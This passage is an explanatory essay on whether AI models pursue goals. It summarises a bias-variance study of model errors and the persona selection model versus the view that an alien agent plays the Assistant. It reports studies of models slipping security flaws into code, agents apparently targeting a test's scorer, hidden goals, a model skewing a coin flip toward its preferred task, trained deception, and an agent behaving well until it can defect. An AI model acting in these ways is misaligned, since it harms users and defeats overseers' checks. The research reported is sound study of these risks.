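Another approach is to look at what models do when they go wrong. If a model makes the same mistake every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, they probably serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

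Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer. Variance measures how far individual answers spread around that average. Suppose an office asks three AI assistants to order 10 boxes of paper and repeats the request four times:

| Assistant | Boxes ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
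| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Assistant A behaves as if it wanted the office to have extra paper. Assistant B makes equally large errors but shows no sign of wanting too much or too little. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence.

The researchers usually gave each question to a model at least 30 times. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and for programming problems they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

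Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting the researchers measured. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, they split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Both halves were similarly accurate, but the mistakes in the longer half were much less consistent. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

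In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their mistakes became less consistent or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

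A larger model can be less erratic than a smaller one even if variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose growth reduces a model's bias² from 9 to 1 and its variance from 3 to 2. Its total error falls from 12 to 3, but the share due to variance rises from 25% to 67%.

Variance is also easier to remove than bias. When Hägele's group averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. With a bias² of 2 and a variance of 8, averaging eight answers would cut the variance to 1 and its share of the total error from 80% to 33%. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a file.

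Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited to tasks with known correct answers, which they needed to measure bias, and they believe training had rewarded roughly the right behaviour for those tasks. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve. The July 2026 attack resembles that case, since the agents seemed to be targeting the test's scorer. Their behaviour was far more like assistant A's than assistant B's.

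A consistent mistake does not always reveal a goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a bias but need not have a goal. Inconsistent actions can also serve a steady goal, as when a burglar tries a window one night and a door the next. The consistency is visible only if one measures the burglar's results rather than the movements.

These findings fit with those of Mazeika's group better than they first seem to, because a model can rank short descriptions of outcomes consistently and still go astray during a long task. It may have stable preferences but lack the skill to pursue them reliably. If so, longer tasks would be the first place to look for more goal-directed behaviour as models improve.

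### The assistant and what produces it

If a model does have goals, there is still the question of whether they belong to the model itself or to a character it plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) distinguishes a language model from the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes in a chat. Much of the text that a model first learns to predict is by or about people. The paper gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story convincingly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. It learns to do this for a huge range of characters, or personas.

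According to the persona selection model, later training selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. If so, people could understand the Assistant much as they understand a character in a novel, by considering what it believes and wants, even though the network that generates its text is nothing like a person.

On the opposing view, the language model is itself an agent with alien goals. It plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals, and it could drop the act if that became useful. This view is named after the shoggoths, shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Marks and colleagues also describe an opposite extreme, in which the model has no more goals than an operating system, and all the goals belong to the characters it plays.

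An agent need not be a human-like character. AlphaZero started from random weights and read no human text, so its pursuit of victory cannot come from such a character. Marks and colleagues expect language models to be different, because a model that can already simulate characters with goals can adapt one of them more easily than it can develop a new kind of agent from scratch.

The two views lead to different expectations:

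| Situation | If the Assistant is the only agent | If an alien agent plays the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards one kind of bad behaviour | The model acquires other traits of a person who would behave that way | The other changes need not follow a human pattern |
| The model continues text outside a chat | It writes a likely continuation | The agent's own goals may influence the text |
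| Dropping the act would pay off | The model stays in character | The model may stop behaving like the Assistant |
| Researchers look inside the network | Its motives resemble those of characters it learned about earlier | Some motives resemble nothing in its stories |

Experiments on training mostly support the persona explanation. Models that learn to slip security flaws into code sometimes go on to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have no obvious technical connection, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The wider change does not occur when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because a harmless person might also write it on request. Researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls such changes and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

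Even an apparently sinister goal can come from fiction. Researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which were about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but paperclips are a stock example in discussions of dangerous AI. The model probably gave the kind of secret goal that an AI in a story would have.

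Text outside a chat gives more mixed evidence. When a request for a poem about cats lacked the usual markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. An alien agent with strong goals of its own would have little reason to do that. In another test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its next task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. When researchers let the model continue the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variations, the model usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas the version before the later training was close to even.

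The coin test shows that the model's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. This counts against the idea that a trained model only predicts what people would write. But the test does not show that something alien has these preferences, because they are the Assistant's own and may have affected other text too.

### What would tell the two views apart

A better test would separate the Assistant from the rest of the model. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that represents being an AI assistant, and pushing the activations the opposite way makes a model behave as if it weren't one. Researchers could repeat the coin test while doing this. If the preference disappeared, it probably belonged to the Assistant. A preference that remained in every character the model played, in code and in several languages would be hard to explain with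 the persona view, especially if no character in the training data would have had it.

A negative result would prove less, because a capable agent waiting for its chance would look exactly like a well-behaved character until the chance came, and a model may behave more carefully when its input looks like a test. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) studied models' ability to recognise their own writing and concluded that if a model has a self, it is the Assistant. This supports the persona view, but recognising its own style doesn't show that a model has a goal.

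A model may also deceive users without any character it plays intending to. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies. Or it might usually play Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In that case neither character would be lying, because Bob really doesn't know the results, but the user would still be deceived. An investigator who looked for a character's intention to lie would find nothing, although the switch would be easy to explain once someone found it.

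Marks and colleagues leave the question open. Interpretability tools may be best at finding representations that models share with human text, which would make models look more human than they are. More training by reward could also create agency unrelated to personas, especially in work that no character in a book has done, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings. Such training expanded considerably in 2025, but the three researchers did not find that their account predicted models' behaviour any less well.

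Even if a shoggoth existed, its goals might be easy to state, since an unwelcome goal need not be a xeno-representation in the sense of Pierucci and colleagues. Making paperclips is an alien aim, but it is easy to understand. Once people knew that a mind had this aim, the intentional stance would work very well on it.

People can now predict many of a model's stated choices and change some of its apparent motives by training it or altering its activations. In the audits, they also understood the shared reason behind dozens of odd habits, though researchers had planted that reason. The mechanism by which a preference leads to a long series of actions remains largely unknown. The obstacles in the audits were practical: missing training data, unreliable translations and searches in the wrong place. A goal that people could never express would limit understanding in principle, but nobody has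 found one in a model.
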